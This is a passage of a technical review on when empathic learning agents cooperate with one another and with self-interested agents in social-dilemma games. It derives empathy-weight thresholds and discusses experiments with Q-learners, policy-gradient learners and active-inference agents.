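# Cooperation among empathic learning agents and with self-interested ones

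## Social dilemmas, learning agents and two kinds of self-interest

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but everyone ends up worse off when all of them do. Overfishing is a common example. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied social dilemmas through small games. Computer scientists now also study them with learning agents, which are programs that begin by acting more or less at random and adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive. An empathic learning agent counts part of its partner's reward as its own. The question is when such agents learn to cooperate with each other, and when an agent that counts only its own reward will cooperate with them.

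The question is hard because learning alone does not produce cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) had two copies of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pair finished with a combined payoff of 2 out of a possible 6, the same as two players who always defect would earn.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its neighbours

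In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. A player who defects on a cooperator gets T (temptation), two cooperators get R each (reward), two defectors get P each (punishment), and a player who cooperates with a defector gets S (the sucker's payoff). The standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

A best reply is the choice that pays most against a given choice of the partner. Here defection is the best reply to everything: it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If the partner cooperates with probability q, defecting beats cooperating by

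q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S) = 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q,

which is positive whatever q is. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, and in a single round mutual defection is the only one, although both players would prefer 3 to 1.

Other payoff orders give milder dilemmas. Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, sort them by two motives for defecting, greed and fear. Greed applies when a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating too (T > R), and fear applies when a player facing a defector gets more by defecting than by cooperating (P > S). In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or each settle for a hare alone, so the only reason to defect is fear that the other hunter will not turn up. In the snowdrift game, also called chicken, two drivers are stuck behind the same drift. The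 only reason to defect is greed, because each driver would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

| Game | Payoff order | Example T, R, P, S | Motive to defect | Equilibria in one round (without randomising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | 3, 4, 2, 1 | fear | both cooperate, or both defect |
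| Snowdrift | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 1, 2 | greed | one cooperates, the other defects |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so two agents will cooperate if each expects the other to. The stag hunt is important here because several mechanisms that produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma work by changing the effective payoffs until the game becomes a stag hunt, or a game in which cooperation is even easier.

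When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did in earlier rounds. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future payoffs count. A payoff k rounds away has weight γ^k, so a steady payoff of r per round is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. At γ = 0.9, endless mutual cooperation is worth 30 and endless mutual defection 10. If the players care enough about the future, cooperation backed by the threat of retaliation becomes an equilibrium. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium too, and equilibrium theory does not determine which one the players will reach. Fatima and her co-authors give this as one reason why researchers turned to models of learning, which include how players arrive at an outcome.

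### How a learner changes its behaviour

A Q-learner keeps a table. Each entry Q(s, a) is a running estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the situation is often just what both players did in the previous round, which makes four situations, two actions and eight entries. After each round the learner moves one entry a small step α towards what it has just experienced:

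Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where r is the reward, s′ is the new situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Most of the time the learner takes the action with the higher entry. With a small probability ε it tries something else, so that it keeps gathering evidence about actions it currently rates as poor.

A policy-gradient learner adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. It changes the parameters θ of its policy π along ∇ log π(a | s) × A, where the advantage A measures how much better things went after the action than a learned critic predicted. Suppose both players cooperate half the time and the learner looks only at the current round. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, while the critic predicts 2.25. The advantages are −0.75 and +0.75, so each update tends to shift probability towards defection. The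 partner's updates do the same. Both players' payoffs then fall, and so does the critic's prediction, but defecting still earns 1 + q more than cooperating. A2C (advantage actor-critic) applies this update almost unchanged. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy, which makes learning steadier but still favours defection.

This process usually ends in mutual defection, but it doesn't have to. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners with a one-round memory can move from mutual defection to cooperation if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. While both players defect, their estimate of defection's value falls towards its true, low value. Once it drops below their estimate for cooperation, which they haven't yet tested,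 both switch. They end up following a rule known as Pavlov or win-stay, lose-shift, which is to cooperate if both players did the same thing last round and otherwise defect.

The result is narrower than its title might suggest. The proof covers only self-play, where both players share one table, so when one switches the other does too. It also requires γ to exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, that fraction equals 1, and γ is always below 1, so the theorem does not apply.

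### Clean Up: a dilemma with many steps

In a matrix game an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real cooperation takes time, comes in degrees and has to be learned as a skill. They defined a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps with two sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the same kind of inequalities as T, R, P and S. The researcher finds those payoffs by running the policies against each other. Because cooperativeness is a matter of degree, the researcher also has to choose the threshold that separates the two sets.

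The most common example is Clean Up, a grid game that *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used with five players. Players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate body of water, and they stop growing once the waste passes a certain level. Every episode starts just past that level, so no apples appear until a player leaves the orchard to clean the water, which earns no reward. Once a few players are cleaning, each of the others earns most by staying in the orchard. Players can also fire a beam that lowers the reward of any player it hits. In the seven-player version from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test games for groups of agents, the beam instead removes its target from play for 50 steps.

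Hughes and colleagues checked that this is a dilemma by disabling the cleaning action for some agents and comparing the rewards of cleaners and free-riders as the number of cleaners changed. Their ordinary policy-gradient agents failed to reach good outcomes. Newer ones do little better. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained five plain PPO agents for 5 million steps, and they rarely cleaned. An agent may fail to clean because free-riding earns more reward, or because the apples arrive later and somewhere else, so it never connects them with the cleaning. The matrix games don't have this second problem.

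Agents built on language models can also free-ride. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a test suite, includes a variant of Clean Up in which such agents write down lessons for themselves between trials. One agent noted that it had gathered 44 apples while others cleaned, up from 12 in the previous trial, without clearing any waste itself. This single note doesn't show how often agents free-ride, but it illustrates the dilemma from an agent's point of view.

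### What empathy means here, and what it does not

Empathy in this literature means that the partner's payoff enters the agent's own objective:

utility = own payoff + e × partner's payoff.

The empathy weight e is how much an agent values one unit of its partner's payoff relative to one unit of its own. At e = 0 the agent is purely self-interested, at e = 1 it values both players' payoffs equally, and a negative e is counter-empathy, where the partner's gain counts as a loss. Psychologists would call this the motivational part of empathy, which is caring how someone else is doing, as opposed to the cognitive part, which is working out how they are doing. The formula does not require the agent to share the partner's feelings.

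Many papers write the same idea as (1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff. Dividing through by 1 − λ gives the conversion:

e = λ/(1 − λ) and λ = e/(1 + e).

So λ = 0.2 corresponds to e = 0.25, λ = 0.5 to e = 1, and λ = 0.6 to e = 1.5. At λ = 1 the agent ignores its own payoff, and no finite e matches that. The division never changes which option scores higher, but it changes the size of the gap between them. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that choose better options with higher probability instead of with certainty. It showed that scaling both weights up has the same effect as making those choices less random.

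Empathy is easily confused with predicting the partner, reciprocating, and sharing a team reward. As an illustration, a partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 and 3, with the standard payoffs.

When the partner cooperates in round 1 and defects in rounds 2 and 3, an agent that predicts these moves perfectly but cares only about its own payoff in the current round defects in rounds 2 and 3, because defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. A reciprocator playing tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, cooperates in round 2 and defects in round 3. An empathic agent with e = 0.5 adds half the partner's payoff to its own. It cooperates in both rounds because it values cooperating at 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and defecting at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. It may have predicted both defections as well as the first agent did.

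A team reward gives each player the sum of the two payoffs. An agent on a team reward would also cooperate in both rounds, for 5 instead of 2, so its moves would match the empathic agent's. But empathy in one agent does not change its partner's incentives, whereas a team reward that the partner also receives removes the partner's reason to defect, because it then gets 6 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5 for defecting.

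Albarracin and colleagues tested whether agents that predict their partner's actions also need to care about the partner's payoff in order to cooperate. Their agents do not learn by trial and error from rewards; they estimate how the partner will act and then weigh the expected payoffs of both players. Over 100 rounds, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation was 0.00 for pairs of self-interested agents. It was still 0.00 when both agents had a model that learns about the partner but λ stayed at 0. With the same model and λ = 0.6, it was 0.95. All of these agents looked only one round ahead, so the comparison shows that prediction does not produce cooperation when agents lack both concern and foresight. It did not test selfish agents with foresight.

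Reciprocity can work in Clean Up without a term for anyone's welfare. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), reciprocating agents scored each action as 1 if it removed waste and 0 otherwise, and learned to match a selfish learner's score. The selfish learner then cleaned far more than it would have among other selfish agents. Hughes and colleagues attribute the failure of simply optimising the group's reward to the lazy agent problem, in which an agent can collect its share of the reward while others do the work. When Morri and colleagues tested QMIX, an algorithm that trains on the agents' combined reward, it fell short of the best total in the prisoner's dilemma and even in the stag hunt.

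### Two agents that care only for themselves

"Self-interested" describes two kinds of agent. A self-interested learner adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise its own reward. A rational strategist knows or infers how its partner responds and chooses the plan with the highest long-run payoff to itself. Both have the same objective (e = 0), but the learner is not just a slower version of the strategist.

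A simple partner shows why that is a mistake. Let the partner cooperate until the first time anyone defects on it, and defect forever after. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. Let γ = 0.9, and let the game run on without restarts. A strategist that knows the rule compares 30 for permanent cooperation with 5 + 9 = 14 for defecting at once, and cooperates. A Q-learner has to find out what defection costs, and it can only find out by defecting. Sooner or later its exploration does so, and from then on cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 1. The learner settles on defection, quite correctly given its experience. Both agents had the same partner, payoffs and discount factor, and one of them ends up with 3 a round and the other with about 1. (If the game restarted every so often, the learner would get fresh chances and might well learn to cooperate.)

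Looking further ahead can by itself make an empathic agent cooperate much more. Albarracin and colleagues paired a mildly empathic agent, λ = 0.3, with tit-for-tat. The agent cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95% when it looked two rounds ahead, and it earned more with the longer view. The extra step helped because tit-for-tat returns a cooperative move in the next round. Against a partner whose behaviour hardly depended on the agent's own moves, the same extra step slightly reduced mutual cooperation.

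The literature uses these terms loosely. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a post for general readers, describes trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. The technical paper behind it calls the same agents boundedly rational, which is the better description, because each treats the other as part of its environment and does not reason about how the other learns. The ambiguity also affects how one reads results. *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy* (Chen and Wang, 2019) reports cooperation between its empathic agent and a "rational" one, and uses Q-learners as comparison agents. If the "rational" agent is also a Q-learner, its cooperation would be a real finding, but it would not show that a strategist would cooperate with the same partner.

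### What "converge to cooperation" can mean

Researchers use at least three measures, which can give different results for the same pair of agents. Albarracin and colleagues count the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, while Morri and colleagues mostly report the total payoff. A pair can earn a high total without mutual cooperation. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, the pair earns 5 a round out of a possible 6, but its mutual cooperation share is zero.

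Clean Up has no obvious equivalent of "both cooperated this round", because agents can sensibly divide the labour, so the group's total reward tends to be the main figure reported. Mohamed and colleagues show that a high total can coexist with severe inequality. In their most productive group, each agent added the others' average reward to its own. The group collected about 1,530 apples an episode, but its poorest member earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Mohamed and colleagues therefore also report the lowest individual return and Nash welfare, an average that drops sharply when anyone is left with little.

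Bertrand and colleagues apply a stricter standard, requiring cooperation to be a stable equilibrium, where neither player could gain by deviating. Pavlov meets this standard when future payoffs carry enough weight. Two strongly empathic agents meet it only under their modified objectives, because either could still add 2 to its actual payoff in any round by defecting while the other cooperates.

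## Fixed concern for the partner: when it yields cooperation and when it is exploited

The simplest empathic agent has a single empathy weight e that stays the same no matter what the partner does. Whether the agent cooperates depends on how e compares with two ratios of the game's payoffs, one that applies when the partner cooperates and one that applies when the partner defects.

### How much concern makes cooperation the best reply

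Suppose the partner is going to cooperate. If the empathic agent cooperates too, both players get R, which the agent values at R + eR. If it defects, it gets T and the partner gets S, which it values at T + eS. Cooperation is the best reply when

R + eR ≥ T + eS, which means e ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Now suppose the partner is going to defect. Cooperating gives the agent S and the partner T, while defecting gives both of them P. Cooperation is the best reply when

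S + eT ≥ P + eP, which means e ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

In this report, the cooperator threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) and the defector threshold is (P − S)/(T − P). Each is what the agent loses by cooperating divided by what the partner gains. With the standard payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 and gives the partner 3, so e has to be at least 2/3. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses only 1 and gives the partner 4, so e = 1/4 is enough. An agent therefore needs less concern to help a partner that is exploiting it than to refrain from exploiting a partner that cooperates.

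An agent with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 wants to do the opposite of what its partner does. At e = 0.5, for example, it values defecting on a cooperator at 5, mutual cooperation at 4.5, cooperating with a defector at 2.5 and mutual defection at 1.5. With this payoff order, two such agents are playing a snowdrift game instead of a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium.

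Other payoffs reverse the order of the thresholds. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, so the cooperator threshold is 1/3. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 2, so the defector threshold is 1. At e = 0.5 the agent values mutual cooperation at 4.5, defecting on a cooperator at 4, mutual defection at 3 and cooperating with a defector at 2, which makes the game a stag hunt.

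Which of the two games appears depends on whether greed or fear is the larger motive for defecting. Let G = T − R stand for greed, F = P − S for fear, and M = R − P for the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. A stag hunt region exists when the defector threshold is the higher one:

F/(G + M) > G/(F + M).

Both denominators are positive, so multiplying out and rearranging gives

(F − G)(F + G + M) > 0.

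The second bracket equals T − S, which is always positive in a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt region therefore exists exactly when P − S is greater than T − R. If T − R is greater, there is a snowdrift region instead. If the two differences are equal, as with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the thresholds coincide. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3 whatever the partner does, so the agent always prefers defection below e = 1/3 and always prefers cooperation above it.

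| T, R, P, S | Cooperator threshold | Defector threshold | Game between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | e = 2/3 (λ = 0.40) | e = 1/4 (λ = 0.20) | snowdrift |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | e = 1/3 (λ = 0.25) | e = 1 (λ = 0.50) | stag hunt |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | e = 1/3 (λ = 0.25) | e = 1/3 (λ = 0.25) | none |

In repeated play, the two regions lead to opposite behaviour in an agent that expects the partner's last move to be repeated and replies to that. In the stag hunt region, the agent cooperates after cooperation and defects after defection, so it plays tit-for-tat even though its concern for the partner never changes. In the snowdrift region, it defects on partners that have just cooperated and cooperates with partners that have just defected. The standard payoffs, which most experiments use, are therefore an unfavourable case for moderate concern.

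Mutual cooperation between two agents is an equilibrium, in terms of what the agents themselves value, when both weights reach the cooperator threshold. The weights don't have to be equal. With the standard payoffs, agents with weights of 0.7 and 2 can sustain cooperation, but two agents with weights of 0.5 cannot.

### Equal concern on both sides

Albarracin and colleagues tested fixed concern with the standard payoffs, in a paper they revised in August 2026. Their agents use active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which an agent picks actions that minimise expected free energy. In these experiments, that mainly means maximising a weighted sum of both players' expected payoffs.

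In each round the agent estimates the probability p that its partner will cooperate. The weighted value of cooperating minus that of defecting is then

5λ − p − 1.

This is zero at λ = 0.40 if the partner is certain to cooperate and at λ = 0.20 if the partner is certain to defect, which are the two thresholds again. The agent cooperates with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(5λ − p − 1))),

where the precision β sets how reliably it chooses whatever it values more. At β = 4, the value in the main analysis, an advantage of 0.5 for cooperating produces cooperation 88% of the time.

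The agents estimate p in one of two ways. A static model uses the moves so far to calculate which action would give the partner the highest payoff. A learned model keeps a large set of hypotheses that differ in how inclined the partner is to cooperate, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistent it is and how much empathy it has. After every round, the agent gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the partner's move. It relies on the learned model when the hypotheses agree and falls back on the static one when they don't.

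Albarracin and colleagues gave both agents the same λ, ran them for 100 rounds per run, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The share of rounds in which both agents cooperated was as follows.

| λ (both agents) | e | With the learned model | With the static model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.70 | 2.33 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

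Cooperation rises steeply around the cooperator threshold, as the derivation predicts, but the rise is smooth because the agents choose probabilistically. Albarracin and colleagues compare it to a phase transition in physics, but they note that the curve stays smooth and that two agents are too few for a true one.

They also calculated the weight at which an agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and obtained λ = 0.420 rather than the 0.40 that applies when the partner is certain to cooperate. Their calculation uses the opponent model's predictions, which give the partner an 88.1% chance of cooperating if the agent cooperates and a 99.8% chance if the agent defects. This makes defecting slightly more attractive, so the agent needs slightly more concern for the partner to offset it. With both chances set to 100%, the same formula gives 2/5, or 0.40. Since the players move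 simultaneously, the partner cannot react to the agent's move within the round, so the extra 0.02 comes from the approximation of treating the partner's choice as if it depended on the agent's.

The learned model raised cooperation at both λ = 0.30 and λ = 0.40. The formula suggests why it did so at 0.30, which lies between the thresholds, where an agent cooperates more readily the less cooperation it expects. If both agents expect cooperation, each cooperates about 12% of the time, so both cooperate in about 1.4% of rounds, close to the 1.5% observed with the static model. Both agents therefore probably defected because each wrongly expected the other to cooperate. Learning from the partner's actual moves would correct that mistake. But the learned version also rewards moves that reveal how empathic the partner is, and Albarracin and colleagues have not yet separated the effect of this reward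 from the effect of better predictions.

Two other results in the paper seem to contradict each other. In both cases the partner had λ = 0.7 and therefore nearly always cooperated, and the agent used the static model. In one set of runs, mutual cooperation was 1.8% when the agent's own λ was 0.2, 11.7% at 0.3 and 46.9% at 0.4. In another, it was 49.1% at 0.20 and 72.7% at 0.25. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the results closely match the two thresholds. An agent that expects certain cooperation should cooperate 1.8%, 11.9% and 50% of the time at weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, while one that expects certain defection should cooperate 50% of the time at 0.20 and 73% at 0.25. The agents in the two sets of runs therefore most likely had different expectations. If so, those in the second set cooperated because they expected the partner to defect, and the lower crossover at 0.20 does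 not show that a little concern is enough for an agent to cooperate with a partner it expects to cooperate.

A test with other payoffs fits the same interpretation. At λ = 0.3, agents using a simplified opponent model cooperated with each other in 17% of rounds when T, R, P and S were 4, 3, 2 and 1, in 78% with the standard payoffs, and in 99% with 8, 5, 1 and 0. Cooperation increased with the temptation to defect, which would be very strange for self-interested agents. It makes sense for empathic agents that expect defection, because cooperating gives the defector more when T is larger. The defector threshold falls from λ = 0.33 to 0.20 to 0.125 across the three games.

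### Prediction cannot replace concern

Pairs of agents with the learned opponent model but no concern for each other never cooperated. Both agents defected in 96% of rounds, compared with 100% for self-interested agents without the learned model. At λ = 0, the value of cooperating minus that of defecting is −(1 + p), which is negative for every p, so no belief about the partner, however accurate, can make cooperation attractive to a selfish agent that considers only the current round.

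Better prediction makes a small difference when an agent already has some concern for its partner. With the partner at λ = 0.7 and the agent at 0.4, the learned model raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. With the agent at 0.2, mutual cooperation rose from 1.8% to 2.2%.

Albarracin and colleagues also tried negative weights. Agents that gave their own payoff a weight of 0.6 and their partner's a weight of −0.4 defected on each other in every round, but purely self-interested agents already did so 99.9% of the time. Because selfishness alone leads to the worst joint result in this game, the harm from counter-empathy would be visible only in agents that would otherwise cooperate.

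### Why a selfish partner exploits fixed concern

The experiments so far paired agents with equal or at least substantial concern. The argument that fixed empathy fails against a selfish partner has four premises:

1. The empathic agent's weight is above the defector threshold, so it prefers to cooperate even with a defector.
2. The weight stays the same whatever the partner does, so the agent keeps cooperating.
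3. The partner cares only about its own payoff, and defecting on a cooperator pays it more than cooperating does (T > R).
4. The partner discovers this.

It follows that the partner will defect, collecting T in every round and leaving the empathic agent with S.

Albarracin and colleagues paired an empathic agent (λ = 0.6) with a selfish one (λ = 0). Over 25 runs of 100 rounds, the empathic agent earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, close to the largest possible gap of 5. Giving the selfish agent a learned model of its opponent did not change the gap.

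The empathic agent was exploited even when it predicted its partner's defections. In a separate test against a partner programmed always to defect, an agent at λ = 0.6 predicted the defections almost perfectly. Its Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where zero is perfect, was 0.001. It still cooperated and earned nothing, while the partner earned 5 a round. Across all the fixed strategies in this test, the agent cooperated in 97% to 100% of rounds. Only tit-for-tat gave both sides a good result, at 2.98 each, because it returns cooperation.

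At λ = 0.6, or e = 1.5, the agent values cooperating with a defector (0 + 1.5 × 5 = 7.5) as much as mutual cooperation (3 + 1.5 × 3 = 7.5), and at any higher weight it prefers that the partner defect. Judged by its own objective, then, the agent is not being exploited. But someone who deploys it to earn payoffs in the game still gets nothing when the partner defects, and the pair together earns 5 a round instead of 6. The absence of any loss under the agent's objective makes this practical problem worse, because more experience will not teach the agent to stop.

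An agent's concern for its partner does not always exceed the threshold for cooperating with defectors. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, an agent at e = 0.5 cooperates with cooperators but defects on defectors, so a selfish partner can't keep exploiting it. The pair may still end up in mutual defection, but a partner that looked ahead would have a reason to cooperate. With the standard payoffs, no weight makes the agent cooperate only with cooperators. A weight between 1/4 and 2/3 makes it cooperate with defectors but not with cooperators.

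These thresholds also qualify the conclusion of Albarracin and colleagues that concern must be strong and symmetric. They found that the payoff gap generally grew with the difference between the two agents' weights. But an agent at λ = 0.5 almost always cooperated with a partner at 0.7, while two agents at 0.3 cooperated little despite being symmetric. With the standard payoffs, cooperation depends on whether the less concerned agent reaches 0.40. Averaging over all pairs with the same difference hides this threshold.

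### Selfish learners discover it by trial and error

In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) tested whether learners would discover the opportunity to defect, which agents that plan from a known payoff table don't test. They trained pairs of Q-learners against each other for 10,000 rounds and repeated each pairing 100 times. Each learner remembered what both players did in the previous round. It began by acting completely at random, and its exploration declined steadily to zero by the end. A selfish learner's reward was its own payoff. A "utilitarian" learner's reward was the sum of both payoffs, which is empathy with e = 1.

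Their prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, for which both thresholds are 1/2. The utilitarian learner's weight was high enough that cooperating was its best reply whatever its partner did. In every run, two utilitarian learners ended up cooperating with each other, while a selfish learner paired with a utilitarian one ended up defecting as its partner cooperated. Opponents also exploited a cooperation-only version of the agent that Morri and colleagues designed.

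Even above the thresholds, a learner may not find its best reply. When Tennant and colleagues replaced the long period of random play with a constant exploration rate of 5%, pairs of utilitarian learners settled on each of the four possible outcomes in about a quarter of the runs. Their estimates changed quickly at the start, and they then stayed with whatever had happened to look good early. So the thresholds describe what an empathic agent would choose if it knew the value of its options, and a learner has to explore enough to find those values.

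Tennant and colleagues also tested other moral rewards that might offer more protection, none of which are empathy in the sense of valuing the partner's payoff:

- A "kind" learner received a bonus of 5 whenever it cooperated. Selfish learners exploited it in every run of the prisoner's dilemma.
- A "deontological" learner lost 5 if it defected on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise received nothing. It had no reason to prefer either action against a constant defector, so it ended up defecting in about half of the runs against one. A selfish learner still exploited it every time.
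- An "equality" learner received more reward the closer the two payoffs were. It defended itself completely against a selfish learner by defecting too. But mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation, and pairs of equality learners finished in mutual defection half the time.

Mixing kindness with equality did not combine their strengths. The mixed learner remained exploitable until equality made up more than 80% of its moral reward, and then it behaved like a pure equality learner. In these experiments, learners that were protected against selfish learners cooperated less reliably with everyone else.

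### When one empathic agent is enough

The exploitation argument also holds only if the selfish partner gains by defecting on a cooperator. In a stag hunt it doesn't gain, because the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is greater than the payoff for defecting on a cooperator (T), so the empathic agent only has to overcome its partner's fear of cooperating alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, showed how concern in just one agent can help. Suppose each agent has a belief p about how likely its partner is to hunt the stag, plays its best reply to that belief, and raises or lowers p according to what the partner does. An agent with weight λ hunts if p is at least

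p* = [(P − S) − λ(T − S)] / [(R − T) + (P − S)].

If both agents start above their p*, they hunt, see each other hunting and become more confident in each other. If both start below it, they choose the safe option and become less confident. A higher λ lowers p*, so more starting beliefs lead both agents to hunt the stag. At λ = (P − S)/(T − S), p* reaches zero. Converted to an empathy weight, this is the defector threshold, e = (P − S)/(T − P). An agent at or above that weight is willing to hunt whatever it expects its partner to do, and a selfish partner that keeps seeing it hunt will eventually hunt too.

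In their first experiment, Peysakhovich and Lerer set R at 2 and both T and P at 1, and varied S, the payoff from hunting alone. With S = −2, a selfish agent hunts only if it is at least 75% confident that its partner will hunt. An agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own needs only 37.5% confidence. No finite empathy weight lowers this threshold to zero, because T equals P, so hunting next to a partner that stays safe hurts the hunter without helping the partner. This fits what they found with policy-gradient learners. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, but it did not guarantee that the pair would hunt together.

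The prosocial agent's own payoff was also higher when the pair reached the better equilibrium. A designer who cares only about one agent's payoff may therefore do better to make that agent care about its partner. The prisoner's dilemma gives the opposite result because one agent's concern can remove its partner's fear of being exploited but not its partner's greed.

The effect was weaker in some larger games. With five agents on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which the least hard-working member limits how well a group project succeeds. The agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even when all five were prosocial.

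They then tested games of many steps on a small grid. In Harvest, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. Making one agent prosocial helped here, because a selfish learner easily discovers the value of waiting once its partner waits. In a grid version of the stag hunt, one prosocial agent made little difference. The stag moved towards the nearest agent, so during early random play that agent tended to run into it alone and be hurt. Even a prosocial agent then learned to keep away, because the learners rarely experienced the payoff from hunting the stag together.

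Tennant and colleagues found a similar gap between the best reply and what selfish learners did. In their stag hunt (T = 4, R = 5, P = 2, S = 1), the utilitarian learner was above the defector threshold of 1/2, and the best reply to its cooperation was to cooperate. Yet selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation with it in only a little over 55% of runs. In their volunteer's dilemma, a snowdrift game (T = 5, R = 4, P = 1, S = 2), the best reply to a cooperator was to defect, but selfish learners still ended up cooperating in over 40% of runs.

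Both results probably stem from how training began. While the partner acts at random, it cooperates half the time, so a selfish learner in the stag hunt averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 by cooperating and (4 + 2)/2 = 3 by defecting. In the volunteer's dilemma both actions also average 3. In these two games the learner can't tell at first which action will be better later, so chance can determine which one it learns. In the prisoner's dilemma the averages are 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and selfish learners defected every time. Tennant and colleagues also found, in a separate test, that a selfish learner in the stag hunt always learned to cooperate with a partner that cooperated from the first round, which fits this explanation. A selfish learner may fail to cooperate with an empathic partner because it forms its habits before that partner becomes reliable.

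Peysakhovich and Lerer also caution that prosocial rewards can slow learning, because they add the variation in the partner's rewards to the agent's own. If the partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent does better by being selfish. They also warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if any part of the game is a social dilemma in which greed is a motive. Their result therefore doesn't transfer to Clean Up, where an agent gains by free-riding once others are cleaning.

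### People who feel empathy for a defector

Empathy can lead people to cooperate even with someone who has just taken advantage of them, so fixed concern may be a less artificial assumption than it looks. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, Batson and Ahmad (2001) had 60 undergraduate women each play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that the other person had already defected. Only 5% of participants cooperated without induced empathy for that person, compared with 45% with it.

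The design rules out two other explanations for cooperation. Participants could not have been hoping that the other person would cooperate, because they knew she had already defected, and they could not have been trying to earn cooperation later, because there was only one round. Almost half of the participants with induced empathy acted as if their concern exceeded the defector threshold.

Batson interprets such behaviour through the empathy-altruism hypothesis. He describes it in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as the claim that feeling sympathy or compassion for someone in need produces a motive to improve that person's welfare for its own sake. The experiment fits this claim, but we cannot tell from a choice in a game alone whether the player cared about the other person or, for example, wanted to avoid feeling guilty.

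The experiment gives only limited support to the idea that human concern is fixed. The sample was small and included only female students, and more than half of those with induced empathy still defected. More importantly, each person made only one decision. An artificial agent at λ = 0.6 will cooperate with a defector for 100 rounds, but Batson and Ahmad did not measure how many of their participants would do so for even two.

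## Empathy that adapts to payoffs: the Adaptive Empathetic Learner

A fixed empathy weight fails against a selfish partner because nothing the partner does can lower it. An obvious fix is to lower the weight when the partner takes advantage and raise it again when things go well. Chen and Wang's Adaptive Empathetic Learner (AEL) does this with a weight that ranges from 1 (equal concern for both players) to −1 (full counter-empathy).

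*Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma* (2017) had already analysed negative weights, along with positive and zero ones, in a single round of play. Those weights were given in advance, whereas AEL computes its weight from the payoffs as it plays.

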